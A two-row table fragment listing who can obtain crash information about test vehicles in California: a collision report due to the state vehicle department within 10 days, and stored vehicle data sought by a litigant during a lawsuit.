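| California's vehicle department | An account of a collision | A company testing vehicles in the state | Within 10 days |
| A person suing over a crash | The vehicle's stored data | Whoever holds it | During the lawsuit, if the holder can or will find it |
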